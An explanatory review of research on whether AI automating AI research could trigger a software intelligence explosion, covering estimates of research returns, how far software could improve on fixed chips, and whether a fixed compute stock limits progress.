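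Because ideas move between fields, a count of the research behind language models is likely to include too much or too little. For example, transformers commonly use residual connections (shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers), an idea that came largely from work on computer vision. Counting only papers about language misses that contribution, but adding all the papers on computer vision includes a great deal of work that has nothing to do with language models. The error could make the estimate of r too high or too low, depending on which group of papers grew faster.

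Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort using OpenAI's computing budget and staff, which grew about 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold a year, respectively, from 2022 to 2025. They gave computing power about two-thirds of the weight, based on its estimated share of research spending, and assumed that software efficiency grew about threefold a year. These numbers give an r of about 0.96, about half the 1.89 they got for language models by counting papers, so changing the definition of research effort moved the result across the threshold.

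Ho and Whitfill suspect that the company-based estimate of r is too low, because OpenAI's researchers draw on work at universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the growth of research inputs and so raise r. But Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that academic ideas may contribute little if nobody can tell whether those ideas will work at the scale of a leading company's models.

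Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 could be too low for a similar reason, since it also uses staff growth at leading companies. If the research effort behind the same progress had grown only half as fast, r would be about 2.1. Rapid hiring may also bring in people who are less productive than existing staff, in which case effective research labour grew more slowly than headcount and the true r is higher. If the new hires are more productive than existing staff, the true r is lower.

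### Gains that the estimates leave out

Most estimates measure improvements in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text or other data. They leave out much of what developers do afterwards, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single such technique often improved a language model as much as using more than five times the computation in training, and occasionally as much as using about 100 times.

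Leaving out gains made after pre-training makes r too low. Forethought thinks that counting them, along with techniques that make models run faster, could raise r by up to a factor of two. But r depends on the rate of continuing gains, and a single fivefold improvement adds about 2.3 doublings only once. To double r, gains after pre-training would have to continue at about the same rate as gains in pre-training. The count of researchers may also leave out some of the labour that produced the gains after pre-training, and including it would offset part of the increase.

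Forethought allows up to another factor of two for new capabilities. A system that can do something its predecessors couldn't may be worth more to research than any number of additional copies. Chan and colleagues similarly note that a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, smarter systems would add more research labour than the equation accounts for, and the estimate of r would be too low.

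Measuring progress by intelligence could also lower r. Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute. Smarter researchers might be extremely productive, but each gain in intelligence might take much more work than a gain in efficiency. There is very little evidence about how these two effects compare, so doubling r for new capabilities seems generous.

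Most estimates of efficiency measure how much computation developers need to train AI systems, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how much computation the systems need to run. Tadepalli tried to correct for this by giving most weight to the computation that a model needs to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, which has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. That record is short and covers only a few openly released models, so Tadepalli combined it with three estimates of training efficiency. The sources disagree about the rate of efficiency progress by as much as a factor of ten, and nobody yet knows whether using training efficiency in place of running efficiency raises or lowers the estimate of r.

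### Using the equation far outside its range

A correct estimate of r could still give a misleading forecast. Economists have tested the growth equation on inputs and outputs that grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would increase research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years, and a relationship that fits slow growth may not hold when growth is that fast.

One flaw in the equation is that, with λ above zero, it implies an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make unlimited progress in five minutes. They would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others. The equation may therefore greatly overstate the first burst of progress after automation,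 even if r is above 1.

The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative in which existing software quality limits how much a sudden influx of researchers can achieve. This avoids the implication of instant progress but is harder to estimate from the available data. For their estimates, Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software has improved at a constant rate, although they think reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped progress up. If these models did so without a matching rise in research effort, r is higher than the long-run average suggests.

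The known errors in estimates of r do not clearly cancel. Forethought's two upward adjustments could together multiply r by four, while Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed chips divides it by three. These are rough judgements, and applying them all to the central estimates for AI would leave r anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.5. The case that growing compute has biased estimates upward seems stronger than the case for the largest upward adjustments, because a software explosion happens with fixed chips by definition, whereas the value of new capabilities is mostly a guess. On this evidence, an r a little below 1 is at least as easy to defend as one well above it.

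### Experiments that could narrow the range

More analysis of the same historical data would probably not help much, because research effort, computing power and software quality all rose together. Ho and Whitfill argue for experiments that change one of them at a time. They would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare each group's progress. If groups with small budgets found nearly as many useful improvements as groups with large ones, past estimates of r would need less correction for the growth in computing power.

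They also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If researchers could identify good methods using only small runs, a fixed stock of chips would limit them less. Such tests would also help separate new discoveries from gains that appear only at a larger scale, such as those from the transformer.

Other experiments would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Existing studies infer this from published papers, which differ in both algorithms and data. An experimenter could hold one constant and vary the other. If most progress came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion somewhat less likely, although AI systems might produce or filter better data.

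The most informative tests would be expensive, because checking whether an improvement works at the scale of the largest models takes enough computing power to train one. The few companies with that much computing power also hold records that outsiders lack. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. These reports would replace some of the guesswork in current estimates of r.

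## How far can AI software improve?

If r is 2, progress accelerates for now, but r could fall below 1 after software improves by one more order of magnitude, or stay at 2 for another ten. How long acceleration lasts depends on how far software is from its ceiling and how quickly returns worsen as it improves.

AI software on a fixed set of chips can improve only up to some limit, because the chips can run only a finite number of different programs. An intelligence explosion depends on the distance between that limit and the first AI systems that fully automate AI research.

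The most detailed estimate of how far AI software can improve comes from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They put it at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or a gain of between a millionfold and ten thousand trillionfold. They first compared AI training with human learning, then estimated how much more efficient than human learning a training process could be.

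### From the first automated researchers to the human brain

Computation is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations such as an addition. Davidson and Houlden assume that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and that a person learns for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. They assume that a company would train the first fully automated researcher with 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI estimated the largest company could use by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times as much computation as a person needs, so AI training would have room to become 4 orders of magnitude more efficient before it matched human learning.

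The comparison is fair only if the trained system does as much research per FLOP as a brain. Davidson and Houlden assume it would, because this roughly fits their definition of full automation, in which 30 AI systems replace each researcher and each thinks 30 times as fast as a person. A company that could run 10²¹ FLOP a second would have the computing power of a million brains, or a thousand for each of 1,000 employees. Davidson and Houlden call the comparison a "very toy calculation" and widen their estimate of the gap to a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

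The figure for the brain leaves out evolution, which shaped the human learning process before any individual started to learn. The genome holds at most about 10⁹ bits, so evolution can't have passed on much ready-made knowledge through it. But evolution did supply a very good learning algorithm, and AI researchers would have to find their own. The brain shows that learning this efficient is physically possible, but not that it is possible on the chips a company owns.

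### Beyond the brain

Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which a training process could be more efficient than human learning. The first three concern what a person learns from, and the other four concern how people learn and work together.

| Possible gain | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data for a network as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000 times | A scaling rule for language models |
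| More time on relevant material | At least 3 to 10 times | People study for 8 hours a day at most |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times | People learn faster from outstanding teachers |
| Escape from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | Judgement |
| Extending the differences between people | 3 to 10 times | A rough conversion of computation into IQ points |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | Judgement |
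| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times | Judgement |

The largest estimated gain, which also has the most explicit calculation behind it, comes from a better balance between a model's size and its training data. According to the Chinchilla scaling rule, which comes from experiments on language models, developers get the most from a given amount of computation when they train on about 20 tokens for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model). The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, which play a similar role to parameters. If it takes in one piece of data a second, it receives about 10⁹ in 30 years, and the rule would call for about two million times as many. A model with a better balance could then match the brain with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation.

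People don't live long enough to learn from that much data, so the brain plausibly gets too little. But a rule for language models may not apply to brains, and one piece of data a second is a very rough description of what a person sees and hears. The range of 10 to 100,000 reflects this uncertainty.

Physical constraints are harder to quantify. Signals travel slowly through the brain, and each synapse changes only in response to nearby activity, whereas the usual training methods for AI adjust a whole network at once. Transformers can also use the same parameters in several places, which the brain can't do with its connections. But chips have constraints too, such as the time it takes to fetch data from memory. Evolution could also shape the brain's hardware and learning process together, which isn't possible when the stock of chips is fixed.

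For the differences between people, Davidson and Houlden use a rough calculation in which doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning is worth about 30 IQ points. An extra 100 points would then correspond to about ten times the computation. For better algorithms, they point out that evolution searches blindly and sometimes settles for poor designs. In the giraffe, for example, a nerve runs down the neck and back up again, ending close to where it started. This is a good reason to think that better learning algorithms exist, but it doesn't show whether they would be 3 times better or 3,000 times better. The last item is coordination. People have to share ideas through language, while copies of an AI system might exchange their internal states directly.

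Multiplying the low ends of all seven ranges gives a gain of about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and that they might have counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to reach human efficiency gives the range of 6 to 16. The cut from 14 to 10 was based on judgement, and it removed more than any item on the list except the first could contribute.

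These are estimates of how much more capable a system could become with the same amount of training computation. Davidson and Houlden think there may be much less room to train an equally capable system with less computation. For instance, no one could train a human-level system with the computation that GPT-4 uses to produce one token. Much of a gain of 12 orders of magnitude would therefore have to come from smarter systems, rather than from running a trillion times as many copies of the same researcher.

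### The other estimate uses the same figures

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts the room for software improvement at about 13 orders of magnitude in the summary and about 12 in the main text. The estimate draws on Davidson and Houlden, whose range has a midpoint of 11, so the rough agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) sets out the derivation. It uses the same 10²⁴ FLOP for human learning as Davidson and Houlden but assumes a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, so the gap to the brain is 5 orders of magnitude. It then adds their 4 to 10 orders beyond the brain, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

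The two calculations differ only in the assumed size and uncertainty of the gap to the brain, so an error in the list of seven gains would affect both equally.

The different training runs also show that the room for improvement depends on how a company reaches full automation. A company that gets there early by using an enormous amount of computation still has inefficient software that can improve a lot, while one that gets there through better algorithms has already made some of the gains on the list. Davidson and Houlden warn that earlier AI systems may find many of the easy improvements before full automation, leaving fewer for the explosion. For this reason, they add 3 orders of magnitude to the room for improvement in a version of their model that starts before full automation.

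### Is the range anything more than a guess?

Some readers of the paper objected that nothing in it justifies the upper limits. They asked why, if a better learning algorithm might bring a 30-fold gain, it couldn't bring a 300-fold or 3-million-fold gain. The known physical limits on computation barely restrict how large the gain could be. These readers also worried that the equations and simulations would make the range look better supported than it is.

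Davidson largely agreed about the evidence. He had asked people with relevant expertise how learning might improve on the brain and how large they guessed each gain would be, then had others review the results. He described the estimate for fundamentally better algorithms as especially ungrounded, but said he had included it because leaving it out would have biased the total downward. He accepted that the range could reasonably be much wider, with more weight on very large explosions. But he denied that the estimates contain no information. Some of the gains come from explicit calculations, and the people he interviewed might have suggested no large improvements beyond the brain, in which case the range would have been much lower.

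He is right that the list is some evidence that the ceiling is well above the brain, but it is weak evidence about how far above. The objection is strongest against the upper end of the range. Someone who rejected all seven gains and kept only the comparison with human learning would still find room for 2 to 6 orders of magnitude of improvement, or a hundredfold to a millionfold. That is enough for a substantial explosion if the other conditions hold.

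History gives a reason to doubt the larger estimates. Davidson and Houlden note that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 orders of magnitude in three years, and that Epoch did not find examples of much larger gains over any period. Even by 2026, the computation needed to match GPT-2 had fallen by only about 3 orders. But these records measure how much less computation developers need to reach a fixed level of performance, and there may be more room to raise performance with fixed computation. Other technologies have also improved more. One reader pointed out that the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, which shows that gains of this size are possible in hardware, though not necessarily in software.

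### How returns might fall on the way up

The standard growth equation has no ceiling, so Davidson and Houlden add one by lowering r a little each time software doubles, by a fixed amount chosen so that r is zero when software reaches the limit. If r starts at r₀ and the ceiling is D orders of magnitude away, then after a gain of x orders

r = r₀ × (1 − x/D)

Halfway to the ceiling, r is half of what it was at the start. Acceleration ends when r falls to 1, which happens at

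x = D × (1 − 1/r₀)

The table uses this formula to show how many orders of magnitude software gains before progress stops accelerating, at the lowest, middle and highest distances in their range.

| Starting r | Ceiling 6 orders away | Ceiling 11 orders away | Ceiling 16 orders away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 3.6 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

With Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 and a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, progress stops accelerating after less than 2 orders of magnitude of improvement. If doubling research labour on fixed chips raises the pace of progress by about 23 percent, as they assume (a λ of 0.3 in the notation used earlier), the pace peaks at less than 15 percent above its level just after full automation. Most of the speed in this case comes from the initial jump in the size of the workforce.

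Software keeps improving after progress stops accelerating. Halfway to the ceiling, after 5.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, it still improves at about 60 percent of its pace just after full automation. Near the ceiling, each doubling takes much longer than the last.

The steady decline in r is a modelling choice, and Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay about the same until software is within one order of magnitude of the ceiling and then collapse. If r stayed at 1.2, progress would keep accelerating for 10 orders of magnitude instead of 1.8, and would end up more than three times as fast as it started. Or returns might worsen much sooner, for example because large gains need huge experiments that a fixed stock of chips can't run. Acceleration could then end almost immediately, even if the ceiling were very far away.

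A higher ceiling also implies a somewhat higher r when full automation arrives. Davidson and Houlden first estimated r at about 1.7 from past data and several adjustments. They then assumed that the ceiling was 10 orders of magnitude away, so that r would fall by 0.17 with each order, and that software would gain about 3 orders by 2030. This brought r down to 1.2. If the ceiling were 20 orders away, the same calculation would give an r of about 1.4.

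### The case for a much smaller explosion

In 2025, Ege Erdil, a co-author of *Estimating Idea Production*, and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden cite this claim and contrast it with their own view that the explosion would probably last for at least several orders of magnitude.

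The two positions may be closer than they look. In the table above, an r of 1.2 and a ceiling 6 orders away give one order of magnitude of accelerating progress, and both numbers are within Davidson and Houlden's ranges. If "last" means that progress keeps speeding up, Erdil and Barnett could be right without a low ceiling, as long as r starts slightly above 1 or falls quickly. If it means that rapid progress stops after a tenfold gain, they need a much stronger claim, because in the model software continues to improve quickly for some time after acceleration ends.

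If AI training really starts 2 to 6 orders of magnitude below human efficiency, as the comparison with the brain suggests, a tenfold gain wouldn't exhaust what is physically possible. Even with that much room, research could stall because finding the remaining improvements takes more computing power than anyone has.

### Six kinds of ceiling

Discussions of an intelligence explosion sometimes take for granted that it would continue until AI was as intelligent as anything could be. Ord thinks it might stop far below that, and distinguishes several limits:

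- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could lose an unbalanced game, and it couldn't predict some chaotic systems.
- **Resources.** The best possible algorithms and hardware would still have only so much energy and material to work with. Our solar system has one star, while the galaxy has about 200 billion.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
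- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far worse than some other kind of program running on the same chips.
- **Training data.** A very intelligent system could remain poor at skills for which it has little data, including those that people can't easily put into words.
- **The starting system.** Progress could stall before any of these limits because of some weakness in the AI system that began the process.

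In a software intelligence explosion, the first three limits are mostly irrelevant, because the existing chips impose a lower one. The last three matter more. Davidson and Houlden include gains from better data and better learning algorithms in their list, so they assume that AI systems could find improvements well outside current practice. If AI systems could only refine the neural networks they started with, the effective ceiling might be several orders of magnitude lower. Two companies that began with different systems could also end up at different levels.

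Ord also considers how growth would slow near a ceiling. His simplest example is the equation for a population that runs out of space:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here A is the system's capability, K is the ceiling and k sets the initial growth rate. The proportional growth rate is k × (1 − A/K), so it is 0.1 percent below k when A is a thousandth of K and 10 percent below when A is a tenth of K. If the ceiling were 12 orders of magnitude away, the slowdown would be barely noticeable over the first 11 of those.

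This is close to the late collapse that Davidson and Houlden mention as a possibility, and very different from their main assumption, in which r has fallen by half after 6 of the 12 orders. Ord offers the equation as an analogy, not a forecast. Still, two reasonable ways of adding the same ceiling give very different explosions, and we can't tell from current data which is more realistic. Ord adds that growth might slow because a system becomes too large or complex to improve, possibly long before it is close to perfect.

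### What an order of magnitude of effective compute buys

Effective compute is an input, so a trillionfold gain in it does not directly measure the gain in capability. According to Forethought, a thousandfold increase has recently produced one improvement as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that rate, a trillionfold gain would produce four more such steps. The model builders largely accept Thorstad's point that exponential growth in inputs yields linear gains in capability. They disagree with him about how much four steps would matter when the first begins from AI that can already do the work of expert researchers.

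Davidson and Houlden note that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so 3 orders of magnitude correspond to three years of progress. That is the time it took to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and again from there to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

They also cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that a millionfold increase might allow a company to run 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A company with 30,000 AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would then have 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast. The extra copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000, or about 3.6 of the 6 orders of magnitude, and the rest goes into making each copy smarter.

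Estimates of how much smarter AI systems could become are mostly guesses. Greenblatt expresses the improvement as a change in rank within a profession and puts it at 8 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden assume that the median technical employee of a leading AI company is about the 1,000th best in the world, 3 orders of magnitude below the best. The new systems would then be ahead of the best human researcher by almost three times as much as that researcher is ahead of the median employee. This extrapolates a pattern seen among human experts to a range where nobody has observed it, since no human ranks above first place.

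All of these conversions assume that each doubling of effective compute will improve capability as much as it has in the past. Davidson and Houlden think this may be too optimistic, because AI companies might have to spend a lot of computation producing high-quality data, which they have historically got from people. The assumption could also be too pessimistic if researchers find methods that make better use of extra computation.

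Ord argues that even unlimited effective compute might leave an AI system worse than people at some kinds of work. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as writing a valid proof or code that passes its tests. When answers can't be scored reliably, more compute may not help much, and performance could level off.

Some measures of capability can also reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite if the system stops making mistakes on the tasks being measured. He thinks much the same is true of the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given rate of success. A system with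 an infinite time horizon could still be uncreative, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

In AI research, an AI system can easily check whether a change makes a program run faster. It is much harder to judge whether a new research direction deserves a month of a company's computing power, and the result may not be clear until the month is over. If AI systems remained weak at such decisions, software could stop improving well below the limit set by the chips.

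## Can a fixed stock of chips hold research back?

Even an AI system with excellent research judgement would have to test most of its ideas, and tests use chips. If a company's automated workforce grew a thousandfold while its stock of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have, on average, a thousandth of the computing power for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but argues against it.

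AI researchers could use the existing chips better, for example by catching errors before a run starts. But there is a limit to how well anyone can design an experiment, and past that limit more researchers would have nothing useful to run. Ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last. With a fixed number of chips, progress would eventually slow down.

The AI systems doing the research need chips too, and a chip can't run one of them and an experiment at the same time. Whitfill and Wu simplify this by holding the compute for experiments constant, as do Davidson and Houlden. Tadepalli leaves the full role of compute in research to future work, so the 56 percent chance that r exceeds 1 doesn't account for a shortage of experiments.

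### How well can labour replace compute?

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. Whitfill and Wu apply it to AI research:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour by people or AI systems, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

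Suppose labour and compute both start at 1 with equal weights, and labour then rises a thousandfold while compute stays fixed. If the two are easy substitutes (σ = 2), research effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √1000)², or about 266. If σ = 1, it rises to √1000, or about 32. If they are strong complements (σ = 0.5), it rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/1000), or just under 2.

| Elasticity | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with 1,000,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
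|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | 250,000 | None |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Whitfill and Wu substitute this formula for research labour in the growth equation and work out when software progress would accelerate without limit under full automation. If the elasticity is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as before, where r measures returns when labour and compute grow together. If the elasticity is exactly 1, better software multiplies only labour's part of research effort, so with equal weights on labour and compute, r has to exceed 2. Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed chips, which cut r to about a third, is an example of this second case.

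If the elasticity is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling and no value of r is high enough for unlimited acceleration. Ideas would instead have to get easier to find as software improves. If they did, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

A ceiling on research effort doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion in the sense used here. If progress rose in proportion to effort, a ceiling of 32 would allow more than two and a half years of software progress in a month, while that pace lasted. A ceiling of 2 would allow only two months of progress in the same time.

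### Evidence from four AI companies

The early argument relied on figures from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought objects that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms learn to reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful, which fast-thinking AI systems might do within weeks.

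Whitfill and Wu instead looked at what AI companies bought. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the company should buy more compute per employee, and the size of the shift reveals the elasticity:

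ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. When the price of compute halves relative to wages, σ is 1 if compute per employee doubles and above 1 if it more than doubles.

Much of the data is rough. The headcounts, from the data provider PitchBook, don't separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental rate of the chips each company was probably using. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year.

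This basic version gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute easy substitutes. But it treats a unit of compute as equally useful for research in 2014 and 2024, although researchers may learn little about a much larger model from a test that was informative when leading models were small. An alternative version assumes that experiments have to grow with the leading models. Whitfill and Wu divide research compute by the compute used in training to get the number of frontier experiments (tests as large as a leading training run) that a company can run.

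The alternative version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. The table shows how both estimates change with the data and method, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | Basic version | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
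| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe all their results as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the basic estimate to 0.89, which is below the threshold. With equal weights, that elasticity would cap research effort at about 300 times its starting level. The standard errors also understate the uncertainty. They rise to 0.66 and 0.42 for the two main estimates when Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in the underlying data.

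### Why the same history gives opposite answers

A made-up example shows how the two versions can differ so much. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages while the largest training runs grow 100-fold. A company responds by buying 100 times as much compute per researcher, which is just enough for each to run as many frontier experiments as before.

The implied elasticity is 2 if we count units of compute, because their relative price fell tenfold and the company bought 100 times as many per researcher. It is zero if we count frontier experiments instead. Each experiment now takes 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so its price rose tenfold, but the company still bought the same number per researcher.

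Neither version is clearly right. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if the basic version were right. But the alternative also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is always a third of training compute, which gives every company the same number of frontier experiments in every year, so we can't tell from the data how companies respond when that number changes.

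Forethought claims that the world can run considerably fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. If companies cut back on these experiments as they became more expensive, labour is probably easier to substitute for them than an estimate near zero suggests. Neither 2.58 nor −0.10 is reliable, because the data are coarse and cover only four companies.

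Later work has not settled whether a fixed stock of chips can hold research back. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues called the evidence mixed, and both they and Cunningham and colleagues still cited Whitfill and Wu on the question.

### Getting more research out of the same chips

As Chan and colleagues point out, scaling laws such as the Chinchilla rule already let researchers extrapolate from very small training runs to full-size ones. More research might improve these predictions. If a run a thousandth of the size were as informative as a full one, the same chips would support a thousand times as many useful experiments. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, this is a one-off gain that leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. For the number of useful experiments to keep up with a growing workforce, the experiments would have to keep shrinking.

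Researchers who can run only small tests might overlook methods that, like the transformer, bring most of their benefit in large training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such methods may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson says a key disagreement about a software explosion is whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

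Forethought replies that if near-frontier experiments were essential, AI progress should have slowed over the past decade, because the number of these experiments fell. This is a fair point, but some of that progress came from using existing methods at larger scales, which a fixed stock of chips would rule out.

Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient at both training and running models, a company can use the same chips to run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, and twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then doubles, whatever the elasticity. Forethought argues that this undermines the original objection, which assumed that an essential input stays fixed. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* also lets new ideas make compute and labour more productive, but leaves out the new kinds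 of experiment that more chips might allow.

The feedback helps much less if experiments have to grow in step with the best models. Suppose a company uses three units of compute to train its leading model and one unit for research, enough for a third of a frontier experiment. Software then becomes twice as efficient. The training run now achieves what six units used to, and the research compute achieves what two used to, which is still only enough for a third of a frontier experiment. As Chan and colleagues note, efficiency gains don't by themselves remove the bottleneck in this case, because they improve training and research in the same proportion.

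The company could instead train an equally capable model with half the compute. That would take 1.5 units and leave 2.5 for research, enough for about 1.7 experiments of the new, smaller size, but its AI researchers wouldn't get any smarter. Davidson and Houlden also expect such savings to run out sooner than gains in capability.

Better judgement might reduce the number of experiments that each discovery takes. In some situations, AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work, according to Chan and colleagues. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company. Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't capture this effect, because they treat all labour as identical. But if one experiment in ten now succeeds, perfect selection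 could raise the success rate at most tenfold, and any further gain would have to come from better ideas.

Researchers interviewed for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, guessed that they would make progress about 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the compute, Davidson and Houlden report. If each further tenfold cut slowed them by another 40 percent, a thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips would each work at about 22 percent of their former speed. Together they would do about 216 times as much work, ignoring duplicated effort. But the researchers guessed about only one tenfold cut, so their answers are weak evidence about the effect of three.

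Some improvements need few or no large experiments. Programmers can speed up existing code, and better scaffolding can improve a model without retraining it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut language model training time by 1 percent. Doubling efficiency would take about 70 savings of that size. Forethought argues that AI researchers need only one productive route and would choose whichever depends least on compute. However, each route has a limited supply of easy gains. Davidson and Houlden think improvements made after training may run into strong diminishing returns unless the underlying model also gets better.

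### If the elasticity is somewhat below 1

Forethought accepts that the elasticity may be below 1 but doubts that it is far below. Estimates from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would mean that unlimited labour could speed up AI research by a maximum of between about 2 and 100 times. Forethought finds a maximum below 10 implausible, and somewhat doubts one below 30, because excellent researchers could do so much to design better experiments and stop failing ones early. It therefore concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. The argument depends on intuitions about a maximum speed that nobody has measured, and Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

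Forethought also points out that labour could in principle replace compute completely, because enough AI systems could work through an experiment's arithmetic themselves instead of running it. This doesn't help when the stock of chips is fixed, since the AI systems would use far more computation than the experiment itself. Overall, Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute rises by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware.

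Forethought expects the exact elasticity, within the range of 0.83 to 1, to make little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems to understate the difference, because after only a thousandfold rise in labour, an elasticity of 0.83 already gives a third of the research effort that an elasticity of 1 would, and the effect on acceleration is more serious.

Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1 with equal weights in their forecasts, so another 1 percent of labour always adds 0.5 percent to research effort. In their scenario, full automation multiplies research labour by 900. At an elasticity of 0.83, compute would then be so scarce that another 1 percent of labour would add only 0.2 percent. Their median r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.5, and progress would slow down from the start of full automation instead of accelerating. They did reduce their estimate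 of r by about a quarter because compute for experiments would stop growing, but that correction doesn't grow with the workforce.

The initial jump in speed would largely remain. A simple calculation by Davidson and Houlden gives a fifteenfold speed-up when full automation arrives. Changing the elasticity to 0.83 reduces this to about 7.5, close to the median of eight they adopt after comparing several methods.

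These calculations hold the number of useful experiments fixed. If better software reduced the compute needed for a useful experiment as quickly as it reduced the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the compute half of the research effort would grow as fast as the labour half. On Davidson and Houlden's numbers, r would then be 2.4 at any elasticity.

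## What if some research tasks resist automation?

The calculations so far start from full automation, but companies may spend years just short of it. Suppose AI can write code and run experiments but can't judge which experiments are worth running. People then have to make that judgement, and a larger AI workforce mostly lengthens the queue of proposals waiting for them.

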